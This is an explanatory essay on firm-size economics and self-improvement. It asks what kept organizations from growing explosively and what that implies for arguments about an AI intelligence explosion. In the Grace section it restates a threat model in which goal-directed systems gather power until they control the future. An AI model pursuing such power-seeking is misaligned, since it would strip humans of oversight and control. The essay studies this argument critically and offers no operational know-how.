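# What kept organizations bounded: internal limits or external checks

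## The argument from organizations that never exploded

Organizations are groups of people who coordinate their work, such as firms, states, armies and churches. They can do things that no single member could, and the people who run them put a good deal of effort into improving them by reorganizing departments, buying better tools, training staff and paying consultants to study their methods. Some organizations have become enormous, but none has grown without limit or kept improving itself faster and faster until it left everyone else behind.

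Economists and historians study what kept organizations bounded for its own sake. The question matters in the debate about AI because of an idea from I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a still better machine, and so on. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, treats this as a question about returns: how much cognitive ability is gained by using cognitive ability to improve itself. Yudkowsky writes of "agencies" rather than "agents" to include well-coordinated groups. By that wording, a firm or a state is also a candidate for an explosion, and there is a long historical record of both.

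The argument from that record goes like this:

1. Organizations outperform individuals at many intellectual tasks.
2. The people in them use that ability to improve the organizations themselves.
3. No organization has exploded.
4. So greater-than-individual ability, applied to its own improvement, does not always produce an explosion, and an AI that improves itself need not explode either.

Organizations that never exploded are a counterexample to the idea that self-improvement must run away. They do not show that an AI's self-improvement would fizzle, because to conclude that we would need to know why the organizations stopped.

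### How good are the premises?

AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* gathers evidence for the first premise, mostly from psychology experiments that gave individuals and small groups the same puzzles. In 1932, Shaw timed individuals and groups of four on reasoning and word problems. The groups did much better, mainly because they reached a solution more often. Part of their advantage seems to have been error correction. On the two problems that nobody solved, the suggestions that groups rejected were mostly wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had rejected them. In 1924, Gordon found that the average of a group's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than the individual guesses, and that larger groups did better. But when Taylor and Faust had people play a version of "twenty questions" in 1952, groups of four did no better than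 pairs.

These studies only partly support the premise, because solving puzzles in a laboratory is very different from running a shipping company. Everyday observation is probably stronger evidence. A hospital, for example, can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors.

Still, organizations are superhuman only in some ways. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between thinking faster, thinking in greater numbers and thinking better. Firms have the advantage of numbers, so they do well on tasks that split into many human-sized pieces. But no number of staff could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. A reader commenting on the AI Impacts page adds that a company's share price often jumps right after it fires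 its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had seen the mistake for years while the company kept making it. Outsiders should not be able to spot such errors in a real superintelligence.

This is a good reason not to call a company a superintelligence, and Good's reasoning did start from a machine that beats people at everything. It is less clear whether it also defeats the argument from organizations. If an explosion requires thoughts that no human could have, organizations could never have exploded, and we can learn little from their record. But if it only requires a great deal of ordinary competent thought aimed at the right problem, they could have, and something stopped them.

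The best-known test case for the second premise is a small research team. The economist Robin Hanson raised it in November 2008, in blog posts that began a long argument with Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called "UberTool" pitching a plan to a venture capitalist. It would build tools for building tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs were low enough to dominate most industries. He then pointed to Douglas Engelbart, who had come close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to make itself better at improving computer tools. In 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.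 Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

Hanson argued that useful tools take thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users, and that a few big insights in one team, however early, are not enough. He asked why anyone who found UberTool implausible should find a small self-improving AI project plausible.

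Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak and left too much outside. A team that writes better software still buys its chips from Intel and its electricity from a utility, and it can improve neither. He borrowed his description of the threshold from nuclear physics. Let *k* be the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. If *k* is below 1, one initial improvement yields 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*) improvements in all, including itself. The total is ten at *k* = 0.9, while at *k* = 1.1 each round is larger than the last and the sum grows without limit. Yudkowsky doubted that using computers to make computers could hold *k* above 1, even if Engelbart had made his own chips. He thought an AI might be different if it redesigned the thing doing the designing. Both men accepted that the team had improved itself without exploding, but they disagreed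 over whether the reason also applies to AI.

### What "exploded" and "bounded" mean

An explosion is self-improvement in which each gain speeds up the next, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Exponential growth at a steady rate does not qualify. A firm that becomes 5 percent more productive every year makes bigger absolute gains each year, but its productivity takes about fourteen years to double and another fourteen to double again.

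Two invented pump makers show that exploding is different from being large. Alder employs twelve people, who rebuild their own machine tools. Each rebuild doubles what a worker can make in a day and takes half as long as the one before, so Alder is, for the moment, exploding. It is still tiny because its owner likes a quiet life and sells only to laboratories. Birch employs 200,000 people and makes most of the country's pumps, but it is stagnant and uses the same methods it used thirty years ago.

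Alder's arithmetic also shows why we shouldn't expect such growth to last. If the first rebuild takes twelve months, the next six and the next three, then all possible rebuilds fit into twenty-four months, and output would have to become infinite by then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research group Forethought, calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the "generation time", and shows that this runaway growth is impossible unless the generation time rapidly approaches zero. A milder kind of growth is faster than exponential but has no date at which it becomes infinite. Suppose Alder's workers need at least a month to learn each new set of tools. Once rebuilds take a month each, output doubles monthly, which is very fast but only exponential. In real organizations, a round of improvement means changing a procedure, retraining people and waiting to see whether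 results got better, which often takes a year or more. Slow rounds might be a large part of why no organization exploded. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that feedback loops run at very different speeds. Technology already helps to improve technology, and finding a loop does not show that the loop is fast.

An organization can be bounded in at least four ways: in its size (measured in staff, revenue or territory), its share of the economy, its lifespan, and its rate of self-improvement. Its share can stay flat while it grows along with the rest of the economy. Its rate of self-improvement bears most directly on an intelligence explosion and is the hardest of the four to measure. Evidence about one kind of bound is weak evidence about the others. If a court split Birch into ten companies, for example, that would cap its size and share, but we still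 wouldn't know why its methods had stayed the same for thirty years.

### Grace's argument about corporations

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes for AI Impacts, made the comparison with organizations most sharply, but she was writing about existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently takes away its control over the future. She does not argue about growth or claim that corporations tried to explode and failed.

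Grace takes what she sees as the basic case for existential risk from AI and replaces "AI system" with "corporation". In the resulting argument, corporations are likely to pursue goals because goal-directed behavior is useful. Those goals are likely to be bad for people, since nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the right ones, and "maximize company revenue" could be useful for a while and very harmful later. Corporations are also far more capable than individuals, so they should either destroy humanity quickly, perhaps after an intelligence explosion, or gather power and resources until they control the future. A couple of pieces do not carry over, such as the step about machine learning training, but Grace thinks the case does not depend on them. She objects that the argument proves too much, because hardly anyone thinks corporations will end the world. They cause real problems,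 but people mostly keep those problems under some kind of control.

She anticipates the answer that something restrains corporations, either because the humans in them can rein them in to some extent or perhaps because corporations are not smart or coherent enough. She replies that the argument for AI risk must then specify that restraint, so that it applies to AI but not to corporations. She does not say this is impossible, and she ends the essay still considering existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though not overwhelmingly likely.

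The same demand applies to growth. People who expect AI to grow explosively and people who are reassured that organizations never did both need to explain what held organizations back, and why it would or would not hold AI back too.

One weakness in Grace's comparison is that it uses corporations, when states are larger and more powerful. Some states have built nuclear arsenals that could do damage on roughly the scale she has in mind, and some have seized great power over their own people with disastrous results. States also restrain companies; no government would let a retailer keep nuclear weapons. The fairly harmless record of corporations may therefore partly reflect what governments allowed rather than how corporations behave when left alone.

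### Ceilings and checks

That last possibility is an example of an external check, a limit imposed on an organization by others, such as rivals, courts, workers, investors, voters or foreign powers. An internal ceiling would stop the organization's growth or self-improvement even if no outsider opposed it. For instance, managers at the top of a growing hierarchy may know less and less about what happens at the bottom, a process that economists have modeled formally.

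Much of what people mean by saying that firms are "made of humans" is the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to pursue your aims instead of their own. Suppose a fund's founder wants it to reinvest everything for five hundred years. The managers have their own lives to lead, and as the fund gets richer they have more reason to raise their salaries. This is an internal limit, because the plan can fail without any outsider interfering. If a king confiscates the fund, that is an external check. Employees can act as either kind of limit. An engineer who hides a mistake from her boss is part of the principal-agent problem. If she threatens to leave for a competitor unless the firm drops a project, she acts as an external check, because her bargaining power comes from the labor market.

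Transaction costs fit the division between internal limits and external checks less well. A transaction cost is the cost of arranging an exchange, beyond the price itself, and includes finding a supplier, haggling, and writing and enforcing the contract. A firm has reason to make a part itself, and so to grow, when these costs are high, and to buy the part when they are low. How far it grows therefore depends on whether managing one more activity itself costs less than contracting for it. A firm may stay small because markets work well, even if no opponent holds it down and nothing fails internally.

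What this history implies for AI depends on what kept organizations bounded. Some internal limits exist because the staff are human. People sleep, talk slowly, forget their training and want things for themselves, and limits that come from those facts may disappear in an organization that runs on AI. Other internal limits may have little to do with being human, so AI might not remove them. Computers working together on a problem also spend time passing messages, and good ideas may get harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

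For external checks, the question is whether outsiders could still impose them. An investor can discipline a firm only while the firm needs the money, and rivals can do so only if they are close enough behind to take its customers. In the 2008 exchange, Hanson listed things that keep one competitor from pulling far ahead of the others, including information leaks, dependence on one another's inputs, and antitrust law. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on the list but disagreed about how much of it would still apply to a project that could supply itself. The items on the list also limit only the gap between competitors, so all the competitors could speed up together even if every item worked perfectly.

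### Removing one limit at a time

We can test whether internal limits or external checks kept organizations bounded by looking at cases where one of the two was weak or absent. A monopoly that the law protects from rivals, for example, has no competition. If competition was what bounded firms, such a monopoly should grow or improve faster than ordinary firms. If it does not, internal limits become a more likely explanation.

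Suppose internal limits alone would stop a firm at *I* employees and external checks alone would stop it at *E*. The firm stops at the smaller number. If *I* is 100,000 and *E* is 60,000, it stops at 60,000, and removing the external checks lets it grow to 100,000. An observer who sees that growth can conclude that the external checks had been limiting the firm's size.

Removing a limit can be a misleading test of whether it mattered when several limits would each have been enough. If *I* and *E* are both 60,000, removing the external checks changes nothing, and an observer may wrongly conclude that they never mattered. Yet they would have stopped the firm by themselves if the internal ceiling had been higher, which is the situation people worry about with AI. Engelbart's team similarly lost its funding, an external check, and if Hanson is right, it also lacked thousands of small insights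 that no budget would have bought it quickly. Even if we imagine the funding restored, we cannot tell which limit would have stopped the team first. Growth after a limit is removed is therefore evidence that the limit mattered, but the absence of growth shows only that another limit was also present.

*I* may also depend on *E*. Competition takes customers from a firm, but it also gives managers a reason to cut waste, fire the incompetent and copy better methods. Without rivals, the firm may grow slack, so that its internal ceiling falls from 100,000 to 50,000 and it ends up smaller than before. An observer who saw the firm stagnate without rivals would probably blame the nature of large organizations, when the cause was the loss of rivals. *E* can also depend on *I*, since a badly run firm gives competitors openings they would not otherwise have had. A case where outside checks were weak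 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what happened inside the organization after those checks weakened.

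## Loss of control and scarce attention in growing hierarchies

In a 1933 preface to a reissue of his book *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight pointed out that the hope of monopoly profits gives every firm a strong reason to expand without limit. Competition can survive only if something equally strong makes firms less efficient as they grow. Knight doubted that economists could say much about what that was, since how efficiency varied with size seemed to him "largely a matter of personality and historical accident". The economist Ronald Coase quoted the passage in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) and asked more bluntly why one big firm does not produce everything.

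The question follows from Coase's own explanation that firms exist because they save on transaction costs. An employer replaces many separate contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. If this saves money, a firm that absorbed the whole economy should save the most.

Coase gave three reasons why a firm might not keep growing. Organizing one more transaction may cost more as the firm grows. The person in charge may also make more mistakes about where to put people and machines. Economists of the time called these two reasons "diminishing returns to management". Finally, large firms may have to pay more for what they need, for example because some people would rather run a small business than a department in a large one. Rising costs in a single line of business are not enough to stop a firm from growing, because it can add a different product.

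Coase expected the costs of organizing to rise when work was spread over a wide area, varied in kind or exposed to changing prices. The telephone should therefore make firms bigger, since it brings distant people closer together. But he added in a footnote that it also makes dealing with outsiders cheaper, so firms will shrink if it lowers that cost more than it lowers the cost of organizing. Any technology that makes communication cheap could likewise make firms bigger or smaller.

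Coase referred his readers to two 1934 articles for a fuller account of diminishing returns to management. In *The Problem of Management and the Size of the Firm*, Austin Robinson argued that coordination gets harder as a firm grows, and that past some size the extra cost outweighs the savings from larger-scale production. In *The Equilibrium of the Firm*, Nicholas Kaldor distinguished between supervision and coordination. A firm can always get more supervision by hiring more supervisors, but it cannot expand coordination in the same way, because one person or a small group has to weigh each choice against all the others to decide what the whole firm should do.

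Kaldor concluded that this limit on a firm's size would disappear in a world where nothing changed, because a firm needs coordination only when conditions change. If he was right, the limit should be tightest for an organization trying to improve itself quickly, because someone has to fit every new method together with everything else the organization does. An organization that keeps doing the same things could grow much larger.

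### Williamson's model of control loss

None of these arguments specifies how large a firm could get. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, expressed the problem as a formula. He began with experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain, each working only from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few steps, and opinions turned into their opposites. After eighteen people had redrawn a picture of an owl, it was recognizably a cat. Participants often believed they had passed on everything important.

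Williamson thought that orders and reports in a hierarchy go through much the same process, with each new level adding one retelling on the way up and one on the way down. A new level also stretches the person at the top, who was already busy and can learn about the new parts of the firm only by knowing less about the old ones. Together, these effects cause control loss, the share of a leader's intention that is lost at each level. Control loss occurs even when everyone wants the same thing, but conflicting goals make it worse. Dessein and Holden (2021), for example, model managers who enjoy power for its own sake, and find that having such managers makes firms smaller, with fewer layers.

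In Williamson's model, one person sits at the top and every manager directly supervises *s* people, a number called the span of control. With *n* levels, there are sⁿ⁻¹ workers at the bottom, and only they make anything. Only a share *a* of the top's intention survives each step down, so a fraction aⁿ⁻¹ reaches the bottom. If a worker under perfect control would make one unit, the firm's output is (a·s)ⁿ⁻¹.

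Workers at the bottom earn a wage *w*, and pay rises by a factor *b* with each step up. Adding up the levels gives a wage bill of about w·sⁿ/(s − b). If *p* is the price of one unit after paying for materials, the firm's profit is

p·(a·s)ⁿ⁻¹ − w·sⁿ/(s − b).

To find the most profitable height, treat *n* as a continuous number and set the derivative of profit to zero:

p·ln(a·s)·(a·s)ⁿ⁻¹ = w·ln(s)·sⁿ/(s − b).

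Dividing both sides by p·ln(a·s)·sⁿ⁻¹ leaves aⁿ⁻¹ alone on the left. Taking logarithms then gives the best number of levels, *N*:

N = 1 + [ln(w/p) + ln(s/(s − b)) + ln(ln s / ln(a·s))] / ln a.

Suppose, for example, that each manager has five subordinates, pay rises by 30 percent per level, and a unit sells for three times the base wage after materials. Each worker at the bottom then costs the firm about 1.35 times the base wage, including a share of the pay of all the managers above, and that figure hardly changes as the firm gets taller. But if each level keeps 90 percent of the intention it receives, revenue per worker starts at 3 base wages and falls by a tenth with every level added. Revenue per worker is about 1.43 base wages in a firm with eight levels, but about 1.29 in a firm with nine, which is less than the worker costs. The eight-level firm makes a profit of about 6,500 base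 wages, and adding a ninth level would turn that into a loss of about 23,000.

The result depends heavily on *a*:

| Share of intention kept per level | Best number of levels | Workers at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 5.3 | about 940 |
| 0.90 | 7.9 | about 69,000 |
| 0.92 | 9.9 | about 1.7 million |
| 0.95 | 15.9 | about 27 billion |

At 0.95 the best firm would need more than three times as many workers as there are people on Earth. This is because in every row the firm stops growing when a little under half of the top's intention reaches the bottom. Halving the loss per level lets the firm add about twice as many levels before reaching that point. Since each level multiplies the workforce by five, doubling the levels at least roughly squares the number of workers.

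A few percentage points of garbling can therefore make the difference between control loss limiting a firm to the size of a large company and barely limiting it at all. Nobody can work out *a* from a company's accounts. Canbäck, in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, the summary of a 2002 doctoral thesis, reports that at the time no American business had more than a million employees or more than ten levels. With the other numbers in the example, a firm of a million people corresponds to an *a* between 0.91 and 0.92. This is weak confirmation, because some value of *a* would have matched almost any maximum size.

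The model also holds the price fixed, however much the firm sells. A real firm with billions of workers would flood its market and bid up wages long before it reached its best height. Price also strongly affects the best size for ordinary firms. If *a* stays at 0.90 and the price falls by a third, from three base wages to two, the best firm shrinks from about 69,000 workers at the bottom to about 140. Control loss is an internal limit, but the size at which it stops a firm depends partly on the market, because rivals who force prices down can lower that size even if the firm's managers communicate as well as before.

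### Is the ceiling real?

Economists who have modeled hierarchies since then disagree about whether there is a limit on firm size. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, by Goubko and Mishin, opens with a review in which the earliest model is Martin Beckmann's from 1960. Beckmann counted only managers' wages and found that they rise roughly in proportion to the size of the firm, so they cannot limit it. Wages behave the same way in Williamson's model, which is why the cost per worker in the example stayed near 1.35, and the limit in that model comes entirely from control loss.

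Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that the limit on a firm's size depends on how bosses check on employees. If employees cannot tell when they are being checked, they have to work properly all the time, and adding levels does not limit the firm. If they know when a check is coming, a limit can appear. In Yingyi Qian's 1994 model, managers both monitor and produce, and profits keep rising with size. Goubko and Mishin's model can give either result, depending on how fast the burden on managers grows with the size of the unit they run. They report that managers' pay rises slowly with unit size, roughly as size to the power of 0.2 to 0.4. In their model, a power below 1 means that growth may have no limit. But pay is an indirect measure of how hard it is to control a large unit, and they say that better estimates are needed to tell which case applies.

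van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, defend Williamson. They cite a 1981 paper that they say refutes Calvo and Wellisz mathematically. They also reject a 1980 model by Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller in which firms can grow forever without losing efficiency, because they think it requires a copy of a message to be more accurate than the original. Even without the mathematical dispute, Calvo and Wellisz do not fully answer Williamson. Surprise inspections discourage laziness, but they do little for a worker who sincerely misunderstood the order.

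The weakest part of Williamson's model is probably its assumption that losses compound at every level and nothing corrects them. Bartlett's subjects saw only the previous person's drawing and could not ask to see the original owl, but a chief executive can visit a factory, read sales figures that no middle manager has summarized, or ask two departments the same question and compare the answers. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn accept that lateral channels like these help, but reply that some information will always have to travel up and down the hierarchy, and that some of it will always be lost. That is true, but a very small loss implies only that firm size has a ceiling, and the table shows that this ceiling could be far above the size of any firm that has existed. A firm might also avoid much of this traffic through selective intervention, letting its units run as if independent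 and stepping in only where that brings a net gain, although this raises incentive problems.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also claim that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, even if nothing around it changes. This conflicts with Kaldor's view that a stable world removes the problem. They simulated one boss and one perfectly honest subordinate. The boss needs information both to give sensible orders and to know what to ask. A slightly wrong picture leads to slightly wrong questions, which bring back worse answers. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions each, control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. It also collapsed in the other two when the researchers extended them.

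The collapse depended, though, on the assumption that poor questions do disproportionate damage to the answers. In an earlier version, the subordinate's answers worsened only in proportion to the boss's questions, and control rose and fell without collapsing. The researchers thought this was unrealistic, citing experiments in which people distort a message more when it makes less sense to them, so they changed it. They say the model proves nothing. It describes one way an organization might fail because of its own misunderstandings, which would limit its lifespan more than its size.

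Canbäck found some direct evidence that size brings problems. In his study of 784 large American manufacturers, diseconomies of scale went with lower growth and profitability. But he compared different firms instead of following the same firms as they grew, so his data cannot separate the effect of size from other differences between large and small firms.

### Scarce talent and attention

In his 1978 article *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, Robert Lucas modeled firms without a chain of command. He assumed that people differ in managerial talent, and that a manager's talent adds less per worker the more workers she manages. In a simplified version of his model, a manager with talent *x* and *m* workers produces x·m^0.8, where 0.8 is an illustrative value. Doubling her workforce then raises output by about 74 percent. She stops hiring when one more worker would add no more than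 his wage.

With these numbers, the best size of a firm rises with the fifth power of its manager's talent. A manager who is 10 percent more talented runs a firm about 60 percent larger, and one who is twice as talented runs a firm 32 times larger. This could explain why most firms are small while a few are enormous. Even the largest firm has a limit on its size, because its manager has only a limited amount of attention to divide.

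In Lucas's model, firms would not get any bigger if everyone became twice as talented. Every manager would want more workers, and competition for them would double wages. A firm's size is limited by how good its manager is relative to everyone else who could be managing, and the labor market determines how many workers she employs. Lucas assumes, without explaining why, that a manager's talent adds less per worker as she manages more of them.

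Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) models an organization in which workers solve the problems they know how to solve and pass the rest up to managers, who specialize in the harder ones. The limit on the hierarchy comes from the time it takes managers to listen to a question and deal with it.

Suppose each worker in a repair company meets ten problems a week and can solve nine. The tenth goes to a manager, who needs two hours for each question. In a forty-hour week she can handle twenty questions, so she can support twenty workers. If she can solve eighteen of the twenty questions, she passes two on to a specialist. A specialist who also needs two hours per question can support ten such managers. The specialist then covers 200 workers and sees only one in every hundred of their problems.

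Much less information has to travel in this company than in Williamson's. Managers never handle routine work, so the company can grow large without passing every instruction through the whole chain. This works only while most problems stay routine. If the company replaced all its methods at once and its workers could solve only half the problems they met, each would send up five questions a week, and a manager could support four workers instead of twenty. Garicano's model therefore supports the conclusion drawn from Kaldor's, that an organization can be very large or can change very quickly, but doing both uses up attention fast. This limit is directly relevant to self-improvement, and it depends on how much attention people have. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), which models firms staffed by AI, also includes finite human attention among the reasons human organizations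 run into decreasing returns.

Garicano's model also shows why "better technology" is too vague an answer to what would raise the ceiling. In the repair company, a good database might let each worker solve nineteen problems out of twenty, so that a manager could support forty workers. A better phone system might allow the same number by cutting the time per question from two hours to one. But the phone system gives the company less reason to train its workers, because each question takes less time, so it moves decisions up to the managers, while the database moves them down to the workers.

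Bloom, Garicano, Sadun and Van Reenen (2014) tested this in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. They combined data on the technology used by American and European manufacturers with a survey of who was allowed to decide what. Their results matched the predictions of Garicano's model. Technology that made information easier to get was associated with more freedom for plant managers and workers, and with wider spans of control. Company intranets, which make communication easier, were associated with less freedom.

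Firms choose their own technology, so those that already tended to delegate may also have bought different software. To address this, the researchers used differences in access that the firms had not chosen, such as telephone costs that varied because of regulation, and the pattern held. That makes the evidence better than a simple comparison. But it concerns where firms make decisions and how many people a manager can handle, and does not show that either technology removed a limit on the size of the whole firm.

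### The Indian textile trial

The best experimental evidence on management and growth comes from India. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants in large family-owned textile firms and compared them with a control group. The consultants introduced practices already standard elsewhere, such as recording quality defects, tracking stock and maintaining machines on a schedule. Productivity rose in the treated plants, and their owners later opened more plants than owners in the control group.

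Because plants were randomly assigned to treatment, it is hard to argue that the treated ones would have done better anyway. The trial therefore shows that these firms had been operating well below what they could achieve with known methods. The researchers concluded that the main obstacle was information. Owners had not heard of some practices and did not believe that others would be profitable, and competition had not forced them to find out.

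The trial gives a reason for that too. Owners rarely trusted anyone outside the family with important decisions, and the size of a firm was closely linked to the number of male relatives who could help run it. A well-run firm that was short of relatives could not easily take over a badly run firm's business, so this internal limit also weakened an external check on bad management.

The link with male relatives is weaker evidence than the effect of the consulting, because the number of male relatives was not randomly assigned. A family may bring more of its sons into a successful business, or a rich family may be both larger and better able to pay for new mills. Still, we would expect this link if trusted attention was the scarce input. The growth after the consulting is also consistent with this, since an owner with regular records of output, defects and stock can monitor a mill he seldom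 visits.

Owners were reluctant to hire managers from outside because they feared the managers would steal, for instance by buying yarn from friends at inflated prices, and Indian courts were too slow to deter them much. Suppose a family has three brothers who can each watch one mill, and a fourth mill would earn 8 percent of its revenue as profit if it were run honestly. If a hired manager would steal 10 percent of revenue and keep the money, the family stays at three mills. If a court would reliably recover half of what he stole, the loss falls to 5 percent, and the fourth mill is worth opening.

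The limit on these firms is better described as internal, because the distrust that kept the mills small is a principal-agent problem. Weak courts are outside the firm, but an external check is something that others impose, and the courts only failed to provide help that the owners needed. The legal system still affects how large a firm can grow before it reaches the internal limit, and the same family might build a much larger company in a country where contracts were easier to enforce.

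Outsiders can therefore raise the internal limit on a firm's size by enforcing its contracts, punishing people who steal from it and training its managers, as well as by competing with it.

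## Incentives, copying and what firm-size data show

By 1985 Williamson no longer thought that control loss explained why firms stop growing. His 1967 model assumed that the people at the top manage everything, so every report goes all the way up and every order all the way down. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) he pointed out that a large firm does not have to work like that. If two rival makers of bicycle parts merged, their new head office could let both carry on as before and step in only where that brought a net gain, for instance by stopping them from building two factories where one would do. The merged firm would then do at least as well as the two did apart, and sometimes better. By the same reasoning, firms could keep merging until one firm made everything.

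This policy is called selective intervention. Williamson set aside legal obstacles such as antitrust law and asked what would still go wrong with the policy.

### Why selective intervention fails

He imagined a manufacturer buying a supplier from its owner-manager, who stays on to run it. So that he works as hard as before, the manufacturer lets him keep his division's profit. It also promises to leave him alone except when it needs him to adapt to something new.

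The manager still collects the profit, but he no longer owns the machines. He can raise this year's profit by running them too hard and skipping maintenance, leaving the repairs to his successor. To guard against this, the manufacturer has to pay inspectors, whereas an owner would have looked after the machines without being watched.

The manager has more to fear from changes to the accounts. Suppose his division makes 100,000 castings a year at a cost of $8 each, and the agreed internal price is $10, so he earns $200,000. Head office can cut the price to $9 and charge him $60,000 toward the cost of the legal department, which leaves him $40,000. When he was independent, he could have responded to a price cut by taking his machines and working for somebody else, but the manufacturer now owns the machines. A contract gives him little protection, because prices have to change with circumstances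 and no contract can foresee them all. Even an honest head office finds it hard to prove to a suspicious manager that a change in the accounts was fair.

Firms therefore tend to pay division managers a salary and audit them. This removes the temptation to wear out the machines but weakens the reward for doing well. Williamson thought the damage was worst where innovation matters. An independent supplier that invents a cheaper process keeps most of the gain, and bears the loss if the project fails. Inside one firm, the division that suggested the project asks for part of the credit, and large differences in pay cause resentment, so management evens them out. If these incentives do weaken as firms grow, large firms will be worse at improving themselves even when they can manage their existing business well.

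One of his examples comes from the economist Branko Horvat, who described a computer center in a socialist enterprise. The center could not cover its costs, so the enterprise's council let the staff share in any improvement. Under a very capable new manager, its results improved enormously. The council then decided that the staff should not earn more than everyone else. It dropped the scheme and handed out the surplus as it saw fit, and the center went back to making losses.

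In 1980 Tenneco, an American conglomerate with nearly 100,000 employees, bought Houston Oil and Minerals, a company of 1,200 people known for aggressive oil exploration. Tenneco agreed to run it as an independent subsidiary and offered its explorers special pay. But Tenneco's managers felt they had to pay everyone by the same standard, and the special terms did not last. By October 1981 Houston had lost 34 percent of its management and 25 percent of its exploration staff, and Tenneco could no longer keep it as a separate unit.

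Williamson called his examples merely suggestive, and he did not count the acquisitions that went well. The limit in the Tenneco case was also partly external. Houston's explorers could leave because smaller producers were offering them a share of the oil they found, so the labor market helped make the broken promise damaging.

The argument is weaker for a supplier whose managers already drew a salary and owned little of the company, because buying the firm takes little ownership away from them. Williamson conceded that the remaining effects on pay and promotion are more speculative and probably smaller. He also described problems with bureaucracy. Managers overestimate how much complexity they can handle, and they do one another favors. They give a failing division a second chance where a customer would have changed suppliers. They may also keep replacing a division's machines one at a time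 when they ought to close the division, because closing it would abolish their own jobs.

Economists disagree about how much of this argument to accept. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, summarizes it as a commitment problem: senior managers cannot credibly promise to leave junior ones alone. He notes that not everyone accepts the argument or even understands it the same way. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really “Impossible”?*, questioned whether “impossible” is too strong a word.

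"Impossible" seems too strong if it means that such mergers cannot be profitable. A merger that gains 5 percent from better coordination and loses 3 percent from weaker incentives is still worth making. But unlimited growth looked profitable because intervention was assumed to be free, and that assumption is wrong. Williamson expected the costs to exceed the gains where a supplier's equipment is just as useful to other customers, because buying from the market already works well there and a merger adds little. A firm should then run out of worthwhile acquisitions long before it absorbs the whole economy. How large it can grow first depends on its line of business, so the argument gives no general maximum size.

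### Influence costs

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in a chapter of *Perspectives on Positive Political Economy* (Alt and Shepsle, 1990), found these arguments strong but thought they focused too much on physical assets. A law firm or a software company has few machines that a careless manager could wear out, so if the misuse of machines limited firms, such companies might have no limit.

They proposed influence costs, which do not depend on machines. These are the losses that arise when people in an organization try to sway its decisions for their own benefit, including the losses when they succeed and the cost of whatever the organization does to stop them. Suppose a head office has $10 million to invest in one of five divisions, and each division assigns two people for a year, at $100,000 each, to make its case. The firm spends $1 million on internal lobbying, even if the investment goes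 to the right division. If a division wins by exaggerating, the firm also loses the difference in value between the best project and the one it chose. Head office could refuse to listen to the divisions, but then it would have to decide without the people who know most about the projects.

Influence costs are a problem for selective intervention even if everyone at the top is honest and keeps every promise, because subordinates have a reason to lobby as soon as somebody has the power to intervene. *More on Selective Intervention* gives a related example from a case study of Oticon, a hearing-aid maker that experimented with a very flat, decentralized organization. Its managers' interventions made the experiment hard to sustain.

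It is less clear whether influence costs limit a firm's size. If the firm in the example doubled to ten divisions with $20 million to invest, and each division lobbied as much as it did before, the firm would spend $2 million on lobbying, the same proportion as before. The costs stop growth only if lobbying grows faster than the firm or the gains from central decisions shrink. Both seem plausible, because divisions in a larger firm have more to gain from lobbying and the head office knows less about each one. But Milgrom and Roberts were explaining why central control has a cost, and their definition does not establish how that cost changes with size.

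### Copying a successful firm

A well-run firm might avoid some of these problems by copying itself instead of absorbing other firms. The essayist Gwern Branwen asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why this has not happened. Some firms are much more efficient than others, and the differences persist. If the best firm could copy itself, its descendants should have taken over one industry after another, and then lost out to still better descendants.

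Branwen argues that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that firms lack replication. Firms vary, and bankruptcy removes some of them, but a spun-off division may have none of what made its parent good, because a firm's competence lies in particular people who cannot be duplicated. A firm may not even replicate itself over time, as new people replace its early staff. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* similarly argues that a new firm may not resemble its parent, because much of a corporation's personality comes from its key officers and chief executives cannot be copied.

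A rule from animal breeding can be used to estimate how much copying matters for firms. The average improvement per generation is roughly the advantage of the selected parents multiplied by the share of it that their offspring inherit. If the firms that survive and found new ones are 10 percent more productive than average, and their offspring keep four-fifths of that advantage, average productivity rises by 8 percent per generation. If the offspring keep only a tenth, it rises by 1 percent, which ordinary turnover in staff and methods could easily cancel. Competition can therefore eliminate many bad firms without producing much lasting improvement. Poor copying is an internal limit that restricts a firm's rate of self-improvement more directly than it restricts its size, since a firm that cannot copy itself can still grow by hiring.

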